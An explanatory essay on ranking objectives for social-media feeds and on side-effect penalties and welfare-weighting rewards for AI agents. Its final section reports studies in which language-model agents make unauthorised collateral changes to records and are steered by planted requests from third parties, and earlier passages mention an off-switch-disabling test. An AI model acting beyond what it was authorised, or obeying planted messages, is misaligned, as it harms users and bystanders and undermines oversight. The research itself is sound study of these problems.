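Suppose 30% of left-wing users and 2% of right-wing users would like one post, and 14% of each group would like another. If the groups are the same size, ranking by average likes puts the first post on top, 16% to 14%, but bridging, which here means ranking by the lower of the two rates, puts the second on top, 14% to 2%. Milli and colleagues found that using readers' stated preferences removed attacks on the readers' own side but not attacks on the other side. Bridging addresses the remaining attacks because the people targeted can withhold their approval. It doesn't help people who aren't on the platform, such as a café owner without an account.

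Twitter used this idea in Birdwatch, now Community Notes, where users write corrections to misleading posts. The system favours notes that people who disagree about the post still find helpful. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2020 Facebook study, in which comments that drew engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be more respectful than comments popular with only one side.

Burton and colleagues compared bridging with other rules in an online experiment on American liberals and conservatives, which the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* (2026) describes. First, 500 people voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on those topics, read a feed of three posts and stated their beliefs again. Burton and colleagues chose the posts in one of five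 ways:

- at random;
- by total engagement;
- by approval from the reader's own side;
- by approval from both sides;
- by how much a post was likely to improve the accuracy of the group's judgement.

Feeds of posts approved by the reader's own side led to the most polarized and least accurate beliefs, yet readers rated those feeds as more insightful. Readers' ratings can therefore favour the feed that misleads them most. Bridging brought liberals and conservatives closer together in some cases, and the accuracy rule led to better factual judgements than either random choice or engagement. Readers saw only three posts and were questioned immediately, so it remains unknown how large or lasting these effects would be on a real platform.

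### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

Until recently, only a platform could test a new ranking on its own users. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) avoided this limit by using a browser extension that reordered X's "For You" feed as people opened it.

A language model counted how many of eight attitudes each political post expressed. The attitudes included support for political violence or undemocratic practices, dislike of the other party, opposition to bipartisan cooperation and biased treatment of political facts. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. During the first three days, before the experiment changed anyone's feed, about a third of the posts that participants saw were political. About a third of those were hostile, or roughly a tenth of all the posts they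 saw.

The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign. After three days without any change, some people got a feed with the hostile posts pushed far down. In a parallel experiment, others got extra hostile posts that matched their own politics. Each experiment had a control group with an unchanged feed. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives these differences from the control groups, with all feelings on scales from 0 to 100:

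| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who finished the study | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The 95% interval for the gain of 2.1 runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be almost zero or about twice the estimate. The evidence is stronger because the two experiments made opposite changes and participants' feelings shifted in the corresponding directions. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The changes in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey.

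Oddly, removing nine tenths of the hostile posts had about the same effect as adding a quarter. ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* reports that the added posts were more intense than usual, which may explain the similarity.

The Meta experiments of 2020 changed whom people heard from or the order of posts, and had little effect on polarization. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, thinks Piccardi and colleagues got a different result because they targeted animosity itself. That seems plausible, but the platforms and election years also differed. Piccardi and colleagues' participants used X in a web browser and agreed to install an extension during a heated campaign. Beckwith, in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can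 alter political attitudes*, notes that nobody knows whether the effects last.

### Five rankers for six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge partly answered the question about duration. Stray, Baker and colleagues invited researchers to propose new rankings, picked three entries with the help of expert judges and added two of their own. The study ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 people. A browser extension applied one of the five rankings to each person's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds, except in a control group of 2,729 who kept the platforms' rankings.

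| Ranker | What it changed | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | 1,312 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on identity | 1,400 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which, for example, liberals took conservative positions | 1,391 |
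| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that both Republicans and Democrats would probably value | 1,433 |
| Add News | Added stories from 95 credible news sources of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | 1,444 |

Across all five rankers, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. The index combined the 100-point ratings of warmth with questions about being friends with people from the other party. All five rankers seemed to reduce polarization, but only the reductions from "Add News" (0.044 SD) and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" (0.042 SD) were statistically significant. The experiment was too small to establish that these two were better than the other three.

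The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they liked the other side more and partly because they liked their own side less. Stray, Baker and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees in the experiment on X, but that figure covers only warmth towards the other party, so the two results don't measure quite the same thing. General trust in other people also rose, by 1.7 points out of 100. Support for political violence, empathy for the other side, news knowledge and well-being did not change significantly. Surprisingly, even Add News did not leave people better informed.

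The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that people spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. The organisers say they don't know why.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD overall. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. News can be depressing, posts that contradict one's picture of the other side can be unpleasant, and both rankers added posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow. The "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" ranker reduced polarization about as much as Add News without a significant decline in experience, so it looks like the best of the five for a platform to try first.

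About 17,000 people installed the extension, but 3,739 answered the final survey. People dropped out of every group at similar rates, and those who left did not differ measurably from those who stayed.

### Letting fewer people dominate the feed on Bluesky

Bluesky, an open-source social network, lets anyone build a feed for its users. Brady and colleagues used this to compare three feeds over the eight weeks around the 2024 election, in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026). They randomly assigned 2,000 users to a feed ranked by predicted engagement, a chronological feed or a "diversified extremity" feed. The third feed lowered the ranking of posts by people who post a lot, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

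Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that, compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Users of the engagement feed thought their network was more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts, a mistake that could make someone more willing to write one. Even so, what they posted, liked and shared did not change significantly.

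The diversified feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and its users judged other people's standards more accurately. After the election, they also enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about how the feed would affect a platform's business, because the instructions required participants to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week. People who found a feed dull could say so in a survey, but they could not gradually stop using it as ordinary users would. Another limitation is that Bluesky's users lean to the left.

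### Ranking by written instruction

In the experiments on X and in the Challenge, language models labelled posts and software then applied a fixed rule. A language model can also do the ranking itself. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) gave three models summaries of the last ten videos a person had watched on YouTube and of the 30 videos YouTube suggested next, and asked them to reorder the 30.

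One instruction was to rank videos only by how well they matched what the person had been watching. Another was to also widen the range of topics and viewpoints and to rank conspiratorial or extreme political videos lower. The table covers people who had been watching right-wing videos, which was most of the politically one-sided cases. It shows the chance that a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above one that was neither, so 50% means no preference. In YouTube's own order, the chance was 48%.

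| Instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match the person's viewing | 61% | 50% | 62% |
| Match it, but diversify and demote | 43% | 24% | 29% |

Without the extra instruction, two of the three models made the problem worse than YouTube's ranking had, although nobody had asked for extreme videos. With it, all three did better than YouTube, but their rankings were somewhat less relevant than without it. The chance that a video on one of the person's main topics ranked above a video on something else was 51% in YouTube's order, 57–61% without the extra instruction and 54–55% with it.

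An instruction in words does not specify *w* or λ. Given the same instruction, the three models in effect penalized extreme content by very different amounts, which an operator could discover only by testing each one. A new version of a model could also change the penalty, even if the instruction stayed the same. Instructions are flexible, though, because an operator can describe an effect in a sentence without first collecting thousands of labels for it.

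### What a platform-wide change might add

A fall of 0.027 SD in polarization would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. It also equals about two and a half years of the long-term rise in the United States, because that rise has been slow. The effect would not be visible in any one person, but a ranking change costs little per user and can reach everyone on a platform at once.

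The Challenge's organisers compare their result with those of one-off efforts such as advertisements, quizzes and arranged conversations, which reduce polarization by an average of 5.4 degrees before the effect wears off. They expect that if a platform adopted one of their rankings, the effect would be larger than the one they found.

The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. If participants did a third of their scrolling on a desktop and the effect grew in proportion, covering phones too would raise it from 1.5 to 4.5 degrees. People who become less hostile also share less hostile material with their friends, who mostly had ordinary feeds in the experiment. If the ranking rewarded different posts, politicians, journalists and other creators would also have a reason to write differently.

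The last of these could be the most important, since creators who compete for a ranking determine much of the content available to rank. But it could also undermine the change, because once creators know that a classifier rewards compassion and personal stories, some will learn to include both in their attacks. Experiments on individual users cannot show which effect would be stronger, so a platform would have to test the new ranking on whole regions or clusters of users.

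The organisers also call the effects of an algorithmic change permanent and potentially compounding, which goes further than their data. Six months is long enough for a novelty to wear off, but too short to show whether the gap would keep shrinking. If the 1.5 degrees is a one-time drop and polarization otherwise keeps rising by 0.6 degrees a year, polarization will return to its starting level in two and a half years, though it will still be lower than it would have been without the change.

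Members of the team are building GreenEarth, open-source ranking software that will let Bluesky users choose such feeds. Probably few users would choose them. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms no more than a few percent of users use the controls that affect ranking, apart from following accounts. The people who choose a less hostile feed may also be the ones who need it least.

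### The classifier as a new proxy

Adding a term for hostility means adding another proxy, with its own errors. Ghasemian and colleagues used a classifier to identify conspiratorial and extreme videos. It found 88% of the videos that human judges had labelled that way, but 38% of the videos it flagged were acceptable, and a platform that demoted everything it flagged would demote those too. Even the two main human judges agreed only moderately. Stray and colleagues (2021) warn that toxicity classifiers can also misread posts with racial and gender bias.

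Even an accurate classifier can distort people's picture of the world. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. Engagement ranking made participants overestimate how much moral and emotional political content others posted. A bridging algorithm showed them less of it, and they underestimated how common some of it was. A feed that hides anger leaves readers less informed about how angry people are, which could matter when they decide how to vote or whether to attend a protest.

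People will also exploit whatever the formula rewards or punishes. Some already try to reduce the reach of accounts they dislike by reporting them, and platforms have responded by capping the influence of such reports.

The classifiers in these experiments also judge a post by its text, which doesn't reveal many external effects. Directions that send drivers down a quiet street contain no insult for a classifier to detect. A false rumour about a café owner could be written as a calm, compassionate personal story and score well on every bridging quality. To catch harms like these, an operator would need information from outside the post, such as traffic counts or a fact-check.

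These are reasons to test a new term carefully and keep revising it, but they are weak reasons to leave it out, because leaving it out amounts to estimating the harm at zero. In the three-post example, an estimate that missed three quarters of the harm to residents was still accurate enough to select the recipe. The danger is greatest when a term has a high weight and relies on a poor classifier, so it makes sense to start with a low weight and raise it as the measurement improves.

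### Whose values the label contains

Someone has to decide what counts as a hostile post. Piccardi and colleagues took their eight attitudes from earlier research on threats to democracy, and one of the eight is opposition to bipartisanship. Many people sincerely believe that their party should not compromise on abortion or immigration, and they may object to a feed that treats this view as a sign of hostility. A post must express four of the eight attitudes to be demoted, so most such posts are unaffected. Democrats and Republicans responded to the change in similar ways, but this doesn't show that the classifier demoted posts from both sides equally.

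Stray and colleagues (2021) criticize the whole procedure because designers deal with one problem at a time, usually after it has become widespread, and first notice the problems that affect themselves and their friends. Surveys don't necessarily correct this. Cunningham and colleagues observe that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the wording "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

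The old formula is no more neutral, since somebody at X chose its weights for likes, replies and reports. But people can argue with a number more easily if the operator publishes it and the definition behind it. Operators can also involve the people affected in designing the formula. In one food donation service, the drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped to build a model of their own preferences, and the service used votes from these models to match deliveries. The participants thought the result was fairer than the old system. This is much easier for a service with a few kinds of member than for a platform with a billion users, where it is also unclear how much each group's vote should count.

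### What it costs in engagement

Companies worry most about losing engagement, and the evidence on this is mixed. The preprint by Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how long people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts. The published version, according to ScienceBlog, reports that people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time there and liked fewer posts in total, though they responded to a slightly larger share of the posts they saw. The Challenge found small losses on two platforms and a small gain on the third. In the experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, hiding toxic posts reduced users' time on Facebook by about 9%, so moving posts down may reduce engagement much less than hiding them.

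Short tests probably exaggerate how much user activity a platform loses by adding quality terms to its ranking formula. Facebook removed many of these terms, including those against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After one month these users were more active than everyone else, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. Companies typically decide whether to launch a change after a test of one or two weeks, which in this case would have favoured the feed without the quality terms.

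The gain on X suggests that its ranking was not already maximizing the time users spent there. A platform in that position can reduce hostility without losing users' time, at least at first. Stray, Baker and colleagues take this as evidence that what is good for society need not be bad for business. But businesses care about more than time spent, and participants in the same study rated their experience as slightly worse.

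An operator also runs out of ways to reduce harm without losing much engagement. As it raises the weight on harm, it first replaces posts with others that are nearly as engaging, and later has to give up its most popular ones. In the three-post example with clicks as the benefit, replacing the rumour with the recipe loses 40 clicks per 1,000 showings and spares other people 60 cents of harm. A weight below two thirds of a click for each cent of harm would leave the rumour in place, and an operator that earns money from clicks has a reason to set the weight that low.

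## Objectives that weigh the welfare of everyone affected

A hostility term in a ranking formula covers only hostility, and someone has to think of each other harm before an engineer can add a term for it. Researchers who work on *agents*, systems that take a series of actions towards a goal, have developed two methods that don't require a list of harms. An *impact penalty* deducts reward when the agent changes the world more than its task requires. The other method adds to the agent's reward a share of the welfare everyone else can expect once it has finished. Someone still has to decide what counts as a change for the first method and how large the share should be for the second.

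### Deducting for lost possibilities

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward at each step as

task reward − β × d(current state, reference state)

Here *d* measures how far the world has moved from some *reference state*, and β sets how much that matters. A flat ban on irreversible actions would forbid an agent from breaking a vase to cross a room a few seconds faster, but also from breaking eggs to make an omelette. A moderate β makes the vase not worth breaking and still leaves the omelette worth making.

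The simplest *d* asks whether the agent could still get back to the reference state. But then one broken vase costs as much as a hundred, and an agent that has to break something anyway has no reason to be careful about the rest. *Relative reachability* instead counts the possibilities that the agent has lost:

d = average over all states *s* of max(R(reference, *s*) − R(current, *s*), 0)

R(x, *s*) is 1 if the agent can get from x to *s* with certainty and 0 if it can't. A discounted version also gives less credit for states that take longer to reach. In one test, a box blocks the agent's way. Pushing it down into a corner is quick but permanent, while pushing it to the right takes slightly longer and leaves it movable. Suppose the world has 100 states, and pushing the box into the corner makes 40 of them unreachable, while pushing it to the right makes only 5 unreachable. The penalties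 are then 0.40β and 0.05β, so if the detour reduces task reward by 1 point, the agent scores higher by taking it whenever β is above about 2.9.

### Compared with what?

The obvious reference state for the penalty is the one in which the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested this choice in a *gridworld*, a tiny world of squares like a board game, which represented a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The agent only had to walk to a goal square, while a dish moved along the belt to a hungry customer who would eat it. Eating the sushi would irreversibly change the world from its starting state, so the agent took the dish off the belt. It did this because the penalty made no distinction between changes the agent caused and changes other people caused.

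A better reference might be the world as it would have been had the agent never acted. The customer eats the dish in that world too, so the agent leaves it alone. But in another test, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so every step with an intact vase counts as a deviation. After collecting the reward, the agent therefore puts the vase back on the belt.

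Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, therefore compare each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized for the rescue only once and has no reason to reverse it. Since some effects come later, they also compare what would follow if the agent stopped acting after either taking the action or doing nothing.

This still fails in an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so breakage is the default and the agent gets no reward for closing the door.

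| Reference state | Bad behaviour | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The start | Blocks changes made by others | Takes the customer's sushi |
| The world if the agent had never acted | Undoes its own good work | Puts the rescued vase back |
| The world if it had skipped its latest action | Leaves delayed harm in place | Doesn't close the door |

I don't think a cleverer reference state can fix all of this, because the last two cases pull in opposite directions.

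Closing the door and putting the vase back both undo an effect of the agent's earlier action. They differ because the agent's employer wanted the vase rescued and didn't want the wind let in, but a reference state contains no information about what anyone wanted.

"Doing nothing" can also be a poor default. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road would crash if its driving system did nothing, so spilling the passenger's coffee would incur no penalty by comparison. For a feed, doing nothing might mean a blank screen, a chronological list or the platform never having existed. Choosing among these is much like choosing between safe preference shifts.

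### Random goals and future tasks

Turner and colleagues call their method *attainable utility preservation*. The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals, which it doesn't pursue. Before each action, the agent works out how well it could achieve each of them if it took the action and if it did nothing, and the penalty is the total difference:

reward = task reward − λ × (Σ |value after acting − value after doing nothing|) / (Σ value after doing nothing)

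Suppose there are three extra goals, worth 10, 6 and 4 to the agent if it does nothing and 10, 3 and 5 if it acts. The absolute differences add up to 4, which is a fifth of the do-nothing total of 20. Multiplying that fifth by the λ of 0.67 that Turner and colleagues used gives a penalty of about 0.13 for the action.

The extra goals can be random. An agent that breaks a machine can no longer do many things with it, so almost any set of goals will include some that the damage affects. In one test, five random goals were enough. The value of λ matters more. Reaching the goal square ended the run, which put every extra goal out of reach and made the fraction equal to 1. The reward for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

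The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, which counts as a gain, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it. But a penalty on gains also discourages useful improvements. Attainable utility preservation, in the version that looks ahead, passed all five of Turner and colleagues' gridworld tests, including the off-switch test. Relative reachability failed two, though Turner and colleagues expect it would have passed with their reference state and a penalty on gains.

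The *future-tasks method*, from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, pays a bonus instead of charging a penalty. It assumes that after the current task the agent will get another, unknown one in the same world, and rewards it for remaining able to do it. Paid without restriction, the bonus would again lead the agent to take the sushi, in case the next task involved sushi. So the method also imagines a second agent that has followed the default course, usually doing nothing, from the start. In a world without chance events, each possible task then contributes

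min(value from the agent's state, value from the default state)

By default the customer eats the sushi, so tasks that need it add nothing to the bonus, no matter what the agent does. Because the default runs from the start, the agent that left the door open also has a reason to close it. In the gridworlds where Krakovna and colleagues could calculate the bonus exactly, the agent caused no side effects and left the sushi alone.

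### Harm to other people's options

All three methods measure what the agent itself can still do, rather than what people can do. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) makes this point about the first two. Suppose a robot takes the only key to a shared workshop. It can still open the door and can put the key back at any time, so it has lost no possibilities. Relative reachability therefore doesn't penalize it, even though everyone else is locked out.

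The same gap would appear in a feed. If the software's model of the world consists of posts and clicks, it can spread a rumour about a café and receive no penalty, because it can still show any post to anyone afterwards. This kind of penalty protects people to the extent that their options coincide with the agent's. That overlap is quite likely when the harm is a broken vase, but much less likely when it is a damaged reputation.

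### Paying the agent for other people's prospects

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, put other people into the reward directly. In their basic setting, the agent does its task and stops, and then others use the same place. A *value function* V gives the total reward that someone can expect from then on, starting from a given state. The agent doesn't know exactly who will come or what they want, so it has a list of possible value functions, each with a probability P(V). At every step it receives

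α₁ × its own reward

and at the last step, which leaves the world in state *s′*, it also receives

γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(*s′*)

γ is the usual discount for later rewards. The numbers α₁ and α₂ are *caring coefficients*. With α₂ at zero the agent ignores everyone else, and with α₁ at zero it ignores itself.

Two other versions replace the sum. The worst-case version uses the lowest V(*s′*) among the value functions that could be the true one. The no-harm version uses Σ P(V) × min(V(*s′*), V(*s₀*)), where *s₀* is the agent's starting state, so the agent loses reward for making people worse off and gains nothing for making them better off.

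A later paper, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of a robot chef in a student kitchen. The robot should clean up, leave some milk and watch out for allergies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two students are equally likely to come in next and one of them is allergic to peanuts.

| What the robot leaves | V, no allergy | V, allergy | Average | Worst case | No-harm |
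| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The kitchen as it was | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A cleaner kitchen | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Peanut biscuits | 18 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 8 |

The basic version leaves the biscuits, the worst-case version cleans, and the no-harm version rates cleaning and not cleaning equally. Even the no-harm version permits some harm, because it counts only each person's total. For example, the robot could finish a student's milk if it left something equally good in its place.

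### How much caring is enough

Alamdari and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld where two agents each have to build a box. Both need the same key to enter the factory, and every step costs 1 point. When the agents worked at the same time, the caring agent's behaviour depended on α₂ as follows, with α₁ fixed at 1:

| α₂ | What the caring agent does | Its reward | Other agent's reward | Total |
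| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

By returning the key, the caring agent loses 1 point and saves the other agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile once the coefficient α₂ exceeds 1/90. By letting the other go first, it loses 8 points and saves the other 8, which is worthwhile only if it cares more about the other than about itself. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from a tiny coefficient. When the agents took turns instead, high coefficients led the first agent to carry wood and a hammer to the factory for the second, and it lost more points doing this than the second would have lost fetching them.

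An agent that gives too much weight to one person's welfare can harm someone else. In another example, Alice loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through her flowers, which lie on the shortest way to an exit. An agent that weights Alice's welfare by a coefficient of 1 walks around the flowers. With a coefficient of 10, it also loses 50 points of its own to build a fence that keeps Bob out, because it counts the 20 points this saves Alice as 200. Bob then has to take a longer route, and the three together end up at least 30 points worse off than without the fence.

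Under this method, an agent that expects a large deduction when it finishes may do better by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if every step reduces the agent's total reward, later rewards count in full, and finishing is always possible.

### What other people want

Be Considerate takes the list of value functions as given. It suggests that a designer could obtain such a list by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but does not attempt this.

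In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) train a simulated robot that shares a gridworld with a cat, where either can hurt the other in a collision. The robot estimates the cat's welfare by calculating how well it would do itself in the cat's position, then takes a weighted average of this and its own prospects. A robot that weighed only its own prospects often hurt the cat, which removed the only danger in the gridworld. Robots that gave the cat more weight learned more slowly but eventually survived without hurting it.

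The approach works for injuries, which nearly everybody dislikes, but not for tastes and needs that differ between people. For example, a robot without allergies that imagined itself in the kitchen would leave peanut biscuits out even if someone there were allergic to them, because they wouldn't harm the robot.

Heitzig and Potham avoid the guesswork by counting what people *could* achieve, whatever they happen to want. A person's power, measured in bits, is

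power = log₂ Σ (chance of attaining the goal)²

summed over all possible goals, with chances discounted for delay. Someone who can choose among 16 goals and be sure of success has 4 bits, and someone with 2 has 1 bit. The measure for a whole population gives most weight to people with little power. In its simplest form it is

combined power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−power)

For these two people it comes to 0.83. Doubling the stronger person's options raises it by 0.08, while doubling the weaker person's options raises it by 0.85, about ten times as much.

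An agent that maximised this would have a strong reason to return the key. It would still need a good model of how people behave and what their actions lead to. The paper offers theory and stylised situations, not experiments. An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), describes algorithms for computing such measures. One drawback of counting options is that a goal that matters enormously to someone counts for no more than one they would never think of pursuing.

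### Adding up everybody's welfare

If the designer knows what each person stands to gain or lose, the coefficients amount to a social welfare function. Korinek and Balwit describe two standard ones. The *utilitarian* function adds up everyone's utility with equal weight. The *Rawlsian* or *maximin* function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the utility of the worst-off person.

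The utilitarian and maximin functions can disagree about the feed with one top slot. Suppose 1,000 showings of the shortcut are worth 100 to readers and harm residents by only 10, while 1,000 showings of the recipe are worth 80 to readers and harm nobody. Suppose also that each side counts as one person and both start equally well off. Under the utilitarian function, the shortcut wins by 90 to 80. Under the maximin function, the recipe wins because residents end up at 0 instead of −10, and it would win even if the shortcut were worth a million to readers. The 2024 paper by Alamdari and colleagues mentions a compromise, the *generalised Gini* function, which gives larger coefficients to people who are worse off. If the worse-off side counts double, the two posts tie at 80, and if it counts triple, the recipe wins.

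Adding up utilities requires a common scale. If Alice's rewards run from 0 to 100 and Bob's from 0 to 10, a plain sum gives Alice ten times the influence, perhaps only because their rewards use different units. Alamdari and colleagues note that the coefficients could correct for this, but that the right correction may be hard to determine.

One could avoid the problem by using only rankings, which need no units. But suppose three people rank three posts:

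- Ana prefers the recipe to the shortcut and the shortcut to a news story.
- Ben prefers the shortcut to the news and the news to the recipe.
- Carla prefers the news to the recipe and the recipe to the shortcut.

A majority of two to one prefers the recipe to the shortcut, the shortcut to the news, and the news to the recipe. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. *Arrow's theorem* concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for society. If such a rule follows unanimous preferences and ranks any two options based only on how people rank those two, it must be a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always prevails. The theorem does not apply to adding up utilities, which also uses how strongly people prefer each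 option, but those strengths must be measured on a common scale.

### Acting on what people agree about

Korinek and Balwit reply that a system doesn't need a complete ranking. People may agree that A is better than both B and C but disagree about how B and C compare. This is a *partial ordering*, and they define a system as socially aligned if it never contradicts that ordering. For example, nearly everybody agrees that saving lives is good and that active discrimination against minorities is bad. People often write such agreements down as rights. Where people disagree, society may leave the choice to the operator or may need to settle it through politics.

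This is a good answer, and it applies more widely than it may seem to, because people who disagree about weights often agree about decisions. In the original version of the three-post example, someone who would count residents a quarter as much as drivers and someone who would count them twice as much can both accept the recipe. In the box-building test, every coefficient between 0.011 and 1 produced the same behaviour.

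Korinek and Balwit note that larger groups generally agree on less, so for a platform with users in every country, the shared ordering may cover few of its decisions. And if agreement need only be nearly universal, the few who dissent may be the people harmed, such as the residents of one street that a city's drivers want to use as a through route.

### Who chooses the weights

When a decision depends on the weight, somebody has to choose its value. One way is to use a citizen panel. The organisers draw members at random, give them evidence and time to discuss it, and then ask them to decide.

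Despite Arrow's theorem, a group can choose a single weight by majority vote if each member has a favourite value and likes other values less the further they are from it. Voting then cannot produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the median favourite beats every alternative. Suppose five members want weights on harm to residents of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 3. The median is 0.5 and the average is 0.94. If the last member exaggerates and asks for 30, the average rises to 6.34 but the median stays the same. Cycles can occur when the group sets several weights at once, such as those for residents, children and wildlife.

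Who sits on the panel matters at least as much as how it votes. If the operator of a navigation app drew members only from its users, the panel would be made up of drivers and leave out other people the app affects. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the legitimacy of a rule for combining views also depends on social conditions, such as the roles people speak in and how they deliberate. The paper proposes recording where each view came from and auditing what the system does over time. Software could also stand in for a panel. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) proposes benchmarks that model individual people and treat them as a jury, though the people being modeled would not be there to object if they were misrepresented.

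Critics may call this approach paternalistic. Korinek and Balwit have a related worry, that an altruist who sets a system's goals according to what they believe society wants becomes a dictator if they are wrong or if society changes its mind. Korinek and Balwit see the greatest risk where no democratic process can correct the altruist.

The charge of paternalism is fair against a system that overrides people's choices for their own good. It is much weaker against one that keeps drivers off a residential street to protect the residents. The risk of paternalism also depends on the reward. An agent that maximises other people's expected returns will press help on them whenever its model predicts that they will benefit. The no-harm version of that reward gives the agent no reason to do this, and a reward based on people's power encourages it to leave them able to decide for themselves.

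### Side effects of language-model agents

Language-model agents now send emails and change records on people's behalf, so researchers can study their side effects outside gridworlds. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 models on 201 office tasks. The researchers listed in advance which changes each request authorised, and counted any other change as collateral damage. For example, if a user asked an agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage and the agent also commented on a linked internal ticket, the comment would count as collateral damage.

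The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that counted as successful. The second figure overstates how often successful work came with damage, because it includes ambiguous requests, which had no goal the agent could fail to meet. Among successful runs on clear requests, the rate was 4.1%. Ambiguous requests were the main problem. When a user asked for "Alice's Q3 Plan email" and there were two, the agent's instructions required it to ask which one, but on tasks like this the agents changed something anyway 38.8% of the time. Models with similar success rates differed greatly in how often they caused damage. GPT-5.4 met the goal in 88.1% of runs and caused collateral damage in 7.5%, while DeepSeek V3.2 met it in 87.6% and caused collateral damage in 23.9%. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

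The list of authorised changes takes the place of a reference state. It handles the sushi and the rescued vase correctly, since it permits what the user asked for and nothing else. But it doesn't account for harm caused by authorised changes. If a user tells the agent to send a cruel email to a colleague, the colleague's distress doesn't count.

An agent that gives weight to other people also has to distinguish their interests from their instructions. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, planted four kinds of everyday hazard in the apps that 16 models were using. In one case, the user had chosen a new password, and an acquaintance emailed to suggest a different one. Requests like this from people other than the user made agents fail 42.2% of the tasks they had otherwise completed. With all four kinds present, Claude Fable 5.1's success rate fell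 from 96.6% to 56.0%. If an agent learned what others value from their messages, anyone who could message it would have a way to steer it.

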